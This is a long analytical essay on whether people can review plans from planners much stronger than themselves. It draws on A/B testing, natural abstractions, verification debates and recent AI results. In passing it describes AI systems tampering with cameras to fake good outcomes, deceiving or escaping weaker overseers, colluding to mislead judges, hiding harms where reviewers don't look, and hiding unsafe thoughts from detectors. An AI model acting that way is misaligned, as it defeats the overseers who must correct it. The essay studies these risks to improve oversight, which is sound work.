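Small harms can be difficult to detect even with millions of users, as Bing's data show. Its engineers considered two long-run measures of how much people use the search engine more important than the success rate. But these measures were so noisy that most decisions to adopt a change relied on short-run measures. The more precise long-run measure had an average standard error of 0.092% per test.

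Suppose the company adopts 100 changes that each improve the success rate but reduce this long-run measure by 0.03%. Only about five of the 100 tests would show a significant decline, and two or three would do so by chance if the changes were harmless. Together, though, the changes would reduce long-run use by about 3%. (There is no sign that this happened at Bing, where the average measured effect of the tested ideas on both long-run measures was slightly positive.)

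The company could catch the problem by withholding all 100 changes from one group of users and comparing that group with everyone else. A 3% loss would be obvious because it is more than thirty times the standard error of an ordinary test. So a reviewer who can't check each small change can still check their combined effect, if someone has kept a comparison group and measured the right thing.

The minister has no comparison group for the two hundred small savings that might bring the cost of Ridge down to £7 billion. Suppose each saving also adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance that a flood will close the airport. An engineer who reviewed any one of them could reasonably call the added risk negligible, but together they add 4 percentage points a year, or a 64% chance of at least one closure in 25 years. Neither the table of cost, noise and journey time nor a list of the ten largest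 savings would show this. The minister would have to ask how all the savings together affect flood risk, fire risk, maintenance and anything else they could make worse.

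## Arguments about plans from much stronger planners

The minister could catch the flood risk at Ridge only by thinking to ask about it. Ministers can often think of the right questions when the planners are human, because they and their engineers know the same kinds of plan and have seen them go wrong in the same ways. Even the Roskill Commission's longest list contained only sites for a fairly ordinary airport. A much stronger planner might search billions of combinations of sites, contracts, machines and laws and recommend one that nobody in the ministry would have considered. Evidence from options that people drew up can't settle whether a short summary of such a plan would be enough, so the debate relies mostly on arguments and a few theorems.

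### Whether people's concerns stay few

One argument for the claim is that people care about a limited number of outcomes, no matter how the planner found its plan. Residents want quiet and taxpayers want low costs whether an engineer or a machine chose the site. If a summary describes a plan by its effects on those outcomes, its length should depend on how many outcomes people care about rather than on who made the plan.

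The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The airport table needed only three columns because the sites were alike in every other way that mattered. None of them would have poisoned a river or required the government to suspend elections. Nobody listed these possibilities as attributes because law, habit and professional training had already excluded such plans. A planner that searches more widely may not share the habits that excluded them.

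Suppose people care about 200 kinds of outcome. If an ordinary plan has a 1% chance of significantly changing each one, a reviewer needs to hear about two of them on average. If an unfamiliar plan has a 20% chance, the average rises to 40, even though people's values haven't changed.

The planner could combine all 40 into one figure for total welfare. This would make the summary very short, but the reviewer would be accepting 40 value judgments without seeing them, as with the council's adjusted rents.

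### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A second argument is about the physical world rather than people's values. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has proposed that most physical systems affect distant things only through a few of their properties. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the molecules' paths, and only the total energy, number of molecules and volume still matter.

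Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims: the information about a system that matters far away from it fits in a summary much smaller than the system; people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind; and many kinds of mind, including AI systems, learn roughly the same ones. If all three are true, a planner could briefly describe the distant effects of even a very strange plan in words the reviewer already knows.

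A summary "much smaller than the system" can still be too large for a reviewer, though. Wentworth's example of a sled on a slope needs perhaps a dozen variables. That is far fewer than the billions that might have mattered, but more than most people would call a few tradeoffs. A national plan involves thousands of such systems. Some summaries, such as the DNA that all oak trees share, are also far too long to keep in mind.

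In their critique *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) agree that the universe has good short summaries at large distances, but point out that Wentworth's theorems don't prove it. The theorems describe which information survives over a distance but don't limit how much survives. Wentworth largely accepted this criticism.

Chan and colleagues also note that many of the theorems concern infinite distances, while most useful concepts apply at moderate ones. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. This is a serious problem for plan review, because people often care about what is close to them. A burial ground under a runway may barely affect the national economy and still be the minister's reason to refuse the site.

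More recent work asks when one mind's concepts are certain to translate into another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different concepts. A concept Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

The first condition means that Λ accounts for everything the two observations have in common. In the second, H measures the uncertainty that remains about Λ, so either observation alone must be enough to work out Λ. Temperature is an example. Two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature. It can be worked out from either part, and once it is known, the details of one part give no further information about the other.

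Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's concept is a natural latent, any concept another agent uses to explain the same observations contains enough information to determine the first agent's concept. They also prove that no other concepts have this guarantee, and that both results hold approximately when their conditions hold approximately. So if the reviewer's concept of a safe airport is a natural latent, a planner with a quite different picture of the world could still work out whether a plan is safe in the reviewer's sense.

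But natural latents don't always exist. House prices in two villages may both depend on the regional economy, but nobody could work out the exact state of the economy from one village's prices. The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, and people would use a much stronger planner because it can predict things they can't. Even where a translation exists, it may be too hard to compute, and a dishonest planner may not provide it.

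### Checking a plan and finding one

Reviewers might not need to understand a plan as well as the planner does, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A person looking for two primes whose product is 8,051 needs 23 divisions if they try each prime in turn. Someone told that the primes are 83 and 97 can check the answer with one multiplication.

In 2022 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every area of research and development. People who could never design a jet engine can put one on a test stand and measure its thrust. If plans are also much easier to check than to find, a reviewer could safely use a planner much better than themselves.

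A pair of factors can be checked by multiplying them, but to confirm that a plan does no serious hidden harm, a reviewer has to rule out every such harm. If one of a plan's 10,000 steps is harmful and the reviewer has time to study 200 chosen at random, the chance of finding the harmful one is 2%. The chance is lower if reviewers tend to look in certain places and the planner knows to hide the harm elsewhere.

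Christiano was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argues in *AGI Ruin* that people cannot check the outputs that would matter most. A powerful AI would consider options that people don't, and its actions would take effect in a world that people only partly understand. To achieve something people can't, it must use knowledge they lack, so they can't work out everything its plan will do. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can fully understand an AI's plan in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field.

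His example is an air conditioner. If someone had shown the design to people in the thirteenth century, they would not have understood why it would produce cold air, because it depends on physical laws they didn't know.

One reply is that they could have confirmed that the air conditioner worked by switching it on and feeling the air, even if nobody present could explain it. But the history of air conditioning also supports Yudkowsky. Chemists developed a new family of refrigerants around 1930, and anyone could easily confirm that they cooled a room. Scientists did not warn until 1974 that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, even though nobody had been trying to hide this side effect.

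Yudkowsky's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports for ordinary plans. Nobody fully understands the effects of a human-designed airport either, and the reviewer only needs to reach the verdict they would reach with full knowledge. Reviewers can also test some ordinary plans, for example by trying a bus timetable for a month. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with "pivotal" acts, meaning actions large enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and with systems that may be trying to deceive their reviewers. In those cases a trial run is often impossible, and one mistake could be fatal.

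### Plans judged by whether people can keep deliberating

If a plan has too many consequences to evaluate, the reviewer could ask a smaller question. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show and looks for actions that lead to good-looking futures. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The AI's model would contain the information that the cameras were wrong, but the reviewer would see only the pictures. The paper discusses how developers could train the AI to reveal what it knows.

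It also suggests a way to use honest answers without evaluating an entire future. Reviewers could judge a plan by whether people stay safe and able to keep thinking, learning and changing their minds, and leave the remaining questions to those people. One reply in the discussion of *ARC's first technical report* explains that the world might become strange faster than people can understand it. The aim is therefore to use narrow questions with clear answers to give people surroundings they can understand while they deliberate.

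This would make the reviewer's list very short, and it protects against mistakes about values. Suppose people are 70% likely to be glad of a new policy. Version A is worth 100 if they are but does permanent damage of 200 if they aren't. Version B is worth only 80, but people can reverse it and lose nothing if they dislike it. On average A is worth 10 and B is worth 56. President Kennedy's choice of a blockade had a similar advantage, since he could still order an air strike a few days later.

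However, "able to keep deliberating" is a broad condition. An AI that knew exactly which arguments would work on people might talk them into something while leaving them alive and well. Reviewers would have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which is not a narrow question. The test also doesn't protect things that people can lose permanently while they are safe and thinking clearly, such as a species or the burial ground at Ridge, and it still needs an AI that answers honestly.

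### What happens to attributes that nobody mentions

In a 2009 essay, Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single human value could lose most of what makes a future worth having. He imagined a mind that had nearly all human values but lacked a dislike of boredom. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. This future would score highly on happiness and beauty, but most people would find it almost worthless.

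The example shows that one omission can be disastrous but not that most omissions are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the concern into a theorem. Their model makes these assumptions:

1. People care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
2. All the attributes draw on a limited resource, so the world can't have unlimited amounts of everything.
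3. The planner's objective counts only some of the attributes, and more of each is better.
4. The planner keeps improving its objective until it gets as close to the maximum as the limit allows.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the planner could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resource to increase a listed attribute, so the state would not be final.

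Suppose the ministry has £100 million to divide between faster journeys (j) and quiet (q), and the value of the result is √j + √q. It initially allocates £10 million to journeys and £90 million to quiet. The planner's objective includes only journeys.

| Spending on journeys (£ million) | Spending on quiet (£ million) | Planner's score (√j) | True value (√j + √q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
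| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first the planner makes things better, so a weak planner that stopped halfway would be a success. A stronger planner with the same objective continues until it has spent all the money for quiet. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in an example about a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but include only two of these in the objective. Whichever two they choose, total value eventually falls below where it started.

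The further the omitted attribute can fall, the worse the result can be. In the table, quiet can't fall below zero, so the ministry still gets a true value of 10. Suppose the planner could sell existing noise barriers for up to £300 million, and each £1 million of sales reduced the true value by 0.2. It would spend £400 million on journeys. Its score would double from 10 to 20, but the true value would be 20 − 60, or −40.

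A second, more general theorem applies when moving far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or undesirable, as often happens when returns diminish. Under that condition, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the planner will eventually bring the total below any given level.

The theorems concern what the planner optimizes, which may differ from what its summary mentions. A planner that optimized for quiet but wrote only about journeys would not sell the noise barriers. But what the planner optimizes and what it mentions can become the same if developers train planners on whether reviewers approve their plans, and reviewers judge by the summary. The planner then has a reason to improve the attributes in the summary at the expense of everything else.

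The second assumption can also fail. A planner that needs healthy workers to build the runway will look after their health even if its objective doesn't mention it, though only as long as it needs them. And some things people care about may need none of the resources the planner could use.

This is a more general form of the problem McClelland found on Pareto frontiers. Options on an ordinary shortlist are usually about average on anything nobody considered, but that protection weakens as the planner searches more options and chooses more strictly among them.

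### Small and large policy changes

Economists have studied a similar question about how much they need to know to judge a policy change. In a 2009 review, Raj Chetty described how measuring a few of people's responses can be enough, without a full model of why they behave as they do.

Suppose a tax of £10 on each air ticket rises to £11 and 100,000 people a year stop flying. These people valued their flights at between £10 and £11 more than the flights cost to provide, since they flew when the tax was £10 but not when it was £11. Society therefore loses about £1.05 million a year. The people who still fly pay £1 more, but the government receives it.

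The economist doesn't need to know whether the others took a train or stayed at home. They were almost indifferent between flying and the next best thing, so switching cost them very little. In general, if people have already made the best choice for themselves, a small change of size h in what they do alters their welfare by roughly

½ × f″ × h²

where f″ measures how sharply welfare curves around the best choice. Ignoring this term is safe when h is small. But if a change is 50 times as large, the ignored term is 2,500 times as large.

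Now suppose the tax rises from £10 to £60. If 100,000 more people stop flying for every extra pound, five million stop in total, losing an average of £35 each, or £175 million together. But airlines might start closing routes once the tax passes £30, so that 200,000 people stop for every further pound. The total loss would then be £310 million, which nobody could have predicted from what happened between £10 and £11.

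Henrik Kleven showed in 2021 that economists can extend the approach to large reforms and to economies with other problems, such as pollution that nobody pays for. But they then have to estimate many more responses, and the method loses much of its simplicity. Some of those responses matter even for a small change. If people who stop flying drive instead, the additional accidents and exhaust fumes harm others, and those effects don't cancel out.

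Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar result about small changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a little more of it, divided by how much of the limited resource it uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is the total value, C is the use of the resource and sᵢ is the level of attribute i. They prove that if the objective contains the most sensitive attributes and the planner doesn't waste resources, any small enough step that improves the objective also improves the true value.

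At the start of the budget example, another £1 million is worth about 0.16 if spent on journeys and 0.05 if spent on quiet, so the minister can judge the first small steps by journeys alone. This works until spending on each reaches £50 million, where the sensitivities are equal. A minister who rechecks the sensitivities after every step will stop there, which is the best possible division, and will have looked at only one attribute of each proposal.

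This is good support for the claim about attributes, but only for plans that stay close to the present situation. The size of the change matters, not how clever the planner is. A very strong planner might suggest a small change, such as a better order for loading aircraft. A proposal to replace airports with something new is more like the £60 tax, because the reviewer could learn little about its effects from small changes to existing airports.

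### Allowing only plans that people can review

A preview like Bostrom's lets the planner propose anything and relies on the reviewer to refuse bad plans. A stricter policy would let the planner propose a plan only if its advantages are few and people can check them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse some rules that would help, including one that leaves every unlisted attribute exactly as it was. Any improvement in the objective is then a real improvement, but the rule can block better plans. In the budget example, the planner couldn't take any money from quiet, so the value would stay at 12.6 instead of reaching 14.1. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody has written down the long list of things the planner must not change.

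Another rule is to move slowly and let people revise the objective after every step. This reaches the best division, provided that the planner doesn't waste resources. Otherwise, it could do great damage to an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain on a listed one before the next review, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The planner must also not interfere with people's ability to change the objective.

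How much people lose by refusing every plan they can't review depends on how many good plans they can review. Suppose a planner can find a million plans whose quality follows a normal distribution. The best will be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. If people can review one plan in a hundred, and those plans are on average no better or worse than the rest, the best of those 10,000 will be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. Refusing 99% of the plans therefore gives up only about a fifth of the possible gain over an average plan.

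There may even be no loss. If the planner's estimates contain as much random error as real variation in quality, the true quality of the plan that looks best out of the million will be about 3.4 above the average. A ministry that could accurately measure the quality of the 10,000 reviewable plans would do better to choose from those.

These figures assume that reviewable plans are as good as others, which may not be true. Stockfish became much stronger when its developers replaced a formula that people could read with a network they couldn't. Plan quality may also not be normally distributed. At Bing, a few ideas produced most of the gains, and a rule that excluded most ideas would probably have excluded most of those few. If Yudkowsky is right, the most important acts have no reviewable version.

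A government might accept these losses for its own plans and still worry about a rival that won't accept them. The rule also gives the planner a reason to look for plans that only seem simple. If a plan passes review whenever it has three clear advantages, the planner will do best with plans whose problems lie outside those three points. Yudkowsky similarly argues that training an AI against a detector of dangerous thoughts partly makes its thoughts safer and partly makes the unsafe ones harder to detect.

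### Research on oversight in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have started to measure how well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to prevent it. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system being overseen were 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general ability. (In chess, a player with that lead expects to score about 91%.) The estimated success rate was about 52% for a debate in front of a weaker judge, but between 9% and 14% for the other three games, which included finding hidden flaws in computer code. The rates fell further as the gap grew.

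The overseers were AI models, not people, and the games greatly simplify real oversight. But the large difference between debate and the other games suggests that the form of review matters as well as the size of the gap. A ministry might do better to hear two planners argue about a site than to search one planner's proposal for flaws. Engels and colleagues caution that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's errors.

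Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. Like Zhu and Cai, they warn that frequent requests for approval make reviewers careless. They add that people who no longer do the work lose the knowledge needed to notice a mistake. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A reviewer who makes the same assumption may approve a good plan and never notice that the agent did something else.

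Mitchell and colleagues recommend designing systems to slow people down at important moments, rotating reviewers, and giving reviewers regular practice at the underlying work. Theirs is a position paper based largely on research about earlier kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how much these measures would help against a much stronger planner.

Laws that require human oversight face a similar difficulty. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that the oversight rules in the European Union's AI Act are poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems will also apply later than first planned, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system.

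The research on tired reviewers is a particular problem for the policy of moving in small steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds only if the world changes little between reviews. If the ministry halves the size of each step, it needs twice as many reviews to make the same total change, which makes careless approvals more likely. Larger steps would leave reviewers fresher, but each step would be more likely to change something the summary left out.

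## Evidence from results that AI systems have already found

Nobody has yet had to review plans made by a system far more capable than people. But AI systems have already found a few things that people had missed, including a rule for running data centers and the answers to two famous problems in mathematics. They have also drafted military plans faster than officers can read them. Some of these results are short and others are enormous, but their length is a poor guide to how easily people can check them.

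### A scheduling rule in seven lines of code

A program called Borg decides which machine in Google's data centers will run each job. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor capacity is still free, and that capacity then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and automatic tests score each version, found a better way to rank the machines. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the whole rule in seven lines of code. In mathematical notation it is

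score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A job would take a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory. Machines with higher scores get higher priority. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory (GB) | c | m | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 4 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |
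| C | 20 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when the two shares are equal and to more when they differ. The job would take half of machine B's cores and leave most of its memory stranded, so B scores badly. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room, so C beats A.

*AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's post announcing the system, reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. An engineer could learn in a few minutes what the rule does and what it achieves.

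The code alone is not enough to show why this rule suits Google better than other rules. A company with different jobs might do better to pack its machines tightly and keep some empty for large jobs. Google's evidence for the rule came first from a simulator that used past workloads, then from a test on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and finally from measurements in the data centers.

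Google could also have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make the choice. Its engineers preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They therefore got readable code without losing performance, whereas Stockfish's developers had to give up their readable formula to get a much stronger engine.

A mistake in the rule could do only limited harm, because Borg first works out which machines can run a job and the rule only ranks those machines. The equivalent in the airport example would be a planner ranking only sites that the ministry had already approved as safe.

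Specifying a goal for the AI system AlphaEvolve can take much longer than reading its answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that they spent many months identifying the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Mathematicians have unusually exact goals, so a government ministry would probably find it harder to specify its own.

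### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible near every point. The conjecture was that the whole map must then be reversible, so no two inputs could give the same output.

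On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map that disproves this in three dimensions. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with suggesting the question and Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable with helping to find the map. The map turns x, y and z into three outputs:

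1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the third formula gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. A longer but routine calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification".

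Finding the map was far harder than checking it. For a typical map of this kind, about 1,300 terms in the determinant would all have to cancel, far more than there are coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

Mathematicians soon explained much of why the map works. Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs lead to the same cubic. If the inputs satisfy a certain equation, someone who knows roughly which factor was the original can recover the input exactly, so the map is still reversible near each point. The remaining step is to choose a set of inputs equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of choice works, but Tao has no completely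 satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

*Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas but can't explain the numbers in front of them. It also notes that the AI gave no explanation. People could therefore be certain the answer was right before anyone could fully say why, so a short, easily checked result doesn't necessarily have a short list of reasons behind it.

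### Seventeen million lines of proof

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has a much longer proof. Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI system Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the proof at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months.

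The proof was nonetheless certified within a day, because nobody had to read it all. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Lean's standard mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
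4. Several separately written checking programs accepted the proof.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter version of the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that it has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000. The compact edition is less than half a percent of the original length but proves the same theorems, and six checking programs accepted it. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, which suggests that the shortest version of an argument isn't the easiest to follow.

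Explaining the proof is taking longer than shortening it. With the help of several AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the part of the proof about the Riemann hypothesis itself. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler claims but does not yet prove any of them outright. The theorem is certain, but there is still no complete explanation in ordinary mathematical language of why it is true.

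### Why a short proof is different from a short summary

An AI system helped Sernau and colleagues cut a proof by more than 99% in five days, but this does not show that an AI system could do the same for a government plan. A proof has only one standard of success: every step must follow from accepted axioms, and the last step must be the theorem. A computer can apply that standard to the short version as easily as to the long one, so the check would have failed if they had cut a necessary step.

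No such check exists for the summary of an airport plan. The summary could leave out the burial ground at Ridge and still be accurate in every sentence, and no program could reject it without information about what the minister cares about.

The short proof also replaces the long one, so mathematicians can ignore the other 16.9 million lines and the theorem is still true. But a minister who chooses Ridge after reading one page about it still gets the whole airport, including every detail the page left out.

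In the Riemann case, the first check was the most like the minister's job. It made sure that the formal statement meant what people thought it meant, which was manageable because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on it. Checking a plan the same way would require a precise statement of everything the minister would object to, and nobody knows how to write one.

### Courses of action for the US Air Force

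Military staff often give a commander several "courses of action", or ways to carry out a mission. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments, called DASH, to see whether AI could help write them. In the first, held in Las Vegas in April, military staff and software developers worked together for two weeks to build prototypes, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

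For the second experiment, six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that recommend a weapon for each target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review one company's solutions to a single problem.

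According to the official account, the tools were about as accurate as humans. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the machine plans would not fully work. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. Both accounts may be right, since the human plans could have had faults too. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 of 300 options would be faulty, and a reviewer would need to know a good deal about sensors and weather to find them.

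Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes the third experiment, in September 2025, which included staff from the United States, Canada and Britain. They had an hour to work on varied problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship.

| | Human staff | AI tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
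| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The comparison favors the tools because it sets the best of several against typical human performance, and the organizers had deliberately put the staff under stress and outside their usual training. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) mentions one participant with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also reworked all the briefing data so its software could use it. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and the task was only one of 13 steps in making an executable plan.

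"Viable" is also a minimum standard. A plan to attack from the north may be viable even if an attack from the west would lose fewer aircraft. The experiments measured how many usable options the tools could produce, not whether a commander could find the best one in a long list. After the second experiment, Ohlund hoped the next tools would show the risk of each option and what it would gain or lose in opportunities and material. That would give a commander a short table much like the minister's, but people would have chosen its columns before the machine made any plans.

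### How far experts agree about research proposals

Research proposals are a better test of judgment, because nobody can quickly find out which of two projects would succeed. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare proposals in their field, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. Estimated human agreement on the final set of 92 pairs was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI model, Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time.

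The 77% probably overstates how often experts agree about ordinary proposals, since Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers made with strong confidence. It also measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the scores didn't take the projects' actual results into account. However, a reader who commented on the *TASTE* forum post estimated that the judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. More time might have increased their agreement, though many leaders have no more time than that to consider a plan.

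The experts should have agreed almost every time if one or two obvious differences had separated the proposals. They may have weighed the same few considerations differently, as two ministers might disagree about noise and cost, and a short summary could still serve each of them well. But they may also have forecast each project's results differently, in which case even specialists could not learn what they needed to know from the written proposal.

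Clear writing can make a research proposal's weaknesses harder to notice. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers available in 2025. Experts compared some of these proposals with human-written papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The experts noticed this gap, but a reviewer from outside the field might not.

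### How carefully people review an agent's plan

People already approve AI agents' plans every day, but researchers have only begun to study how well they judge them. In a 2025 experiment, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju had 248 people work with an agent that planned everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and then carried them out step by step. The agent worked well when its plan was good and people were suitably involved in carrying it out. But people tended to trust plans that merely looked plausible.

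Experience doesn't remove the problem. The programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do also tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. In their review of this research by Dhanorkar and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues explain that such shortcuts are practical when there is too much to read. The programmers were more likely to over-rely on the agent when the work was slightly outside their expertise, for example in an unfamiliar programming language. An airport plan is usually much further outside the expertise of the minister reviewing it.

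Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer could guard against this by writing down what a good plan should achieve and what would rule a plan out before reading the summary.

The Air Force participants came to trust their tools within a single experiment. One lieutenant, initially a sceptic, told Henley that getting "about 80% solutions" had increased her trust. That was reasonable for someone who could supply the other 20% herself, but a reviewer who couldn't would have less reason to trust the tools.

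### Clear goals and missing failures

Most of these successes come from problems with a clear goal. AI systems already do very well when their answers can be checked against a benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because success was measurable, and they note that on tasks that are hard to supervise, flawed human judgment could let an automated researcher's errors go unnoticed.

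Companies also have more reason to publish their successes than their failures. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of more than 50 open mathematics problems and improved on it in 20%, but for data centers and chip design it describes only improvements. Zhu and Cai warn that companies' own reports often lack a full count of attempts and any independent replication, and that one success is little evidence of how often a system fails.

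None of these cases involves a long-range social plan from a planner far more capable than its reviewers. The Air Force problems lasted an hour, and a bad scheduling rule would show up in Google's measurements. Nobody has asked such a planner to redesign a country's schools or transport over twenty years, had officials approve the plan from a summary, and then looked at what happened. Researchers could run a smaller test by hiding known flaws in long plans and counting how many the reviewers find. But people would have to invent those flaws, so the test would reveal little about harms that only the planner could foresee.
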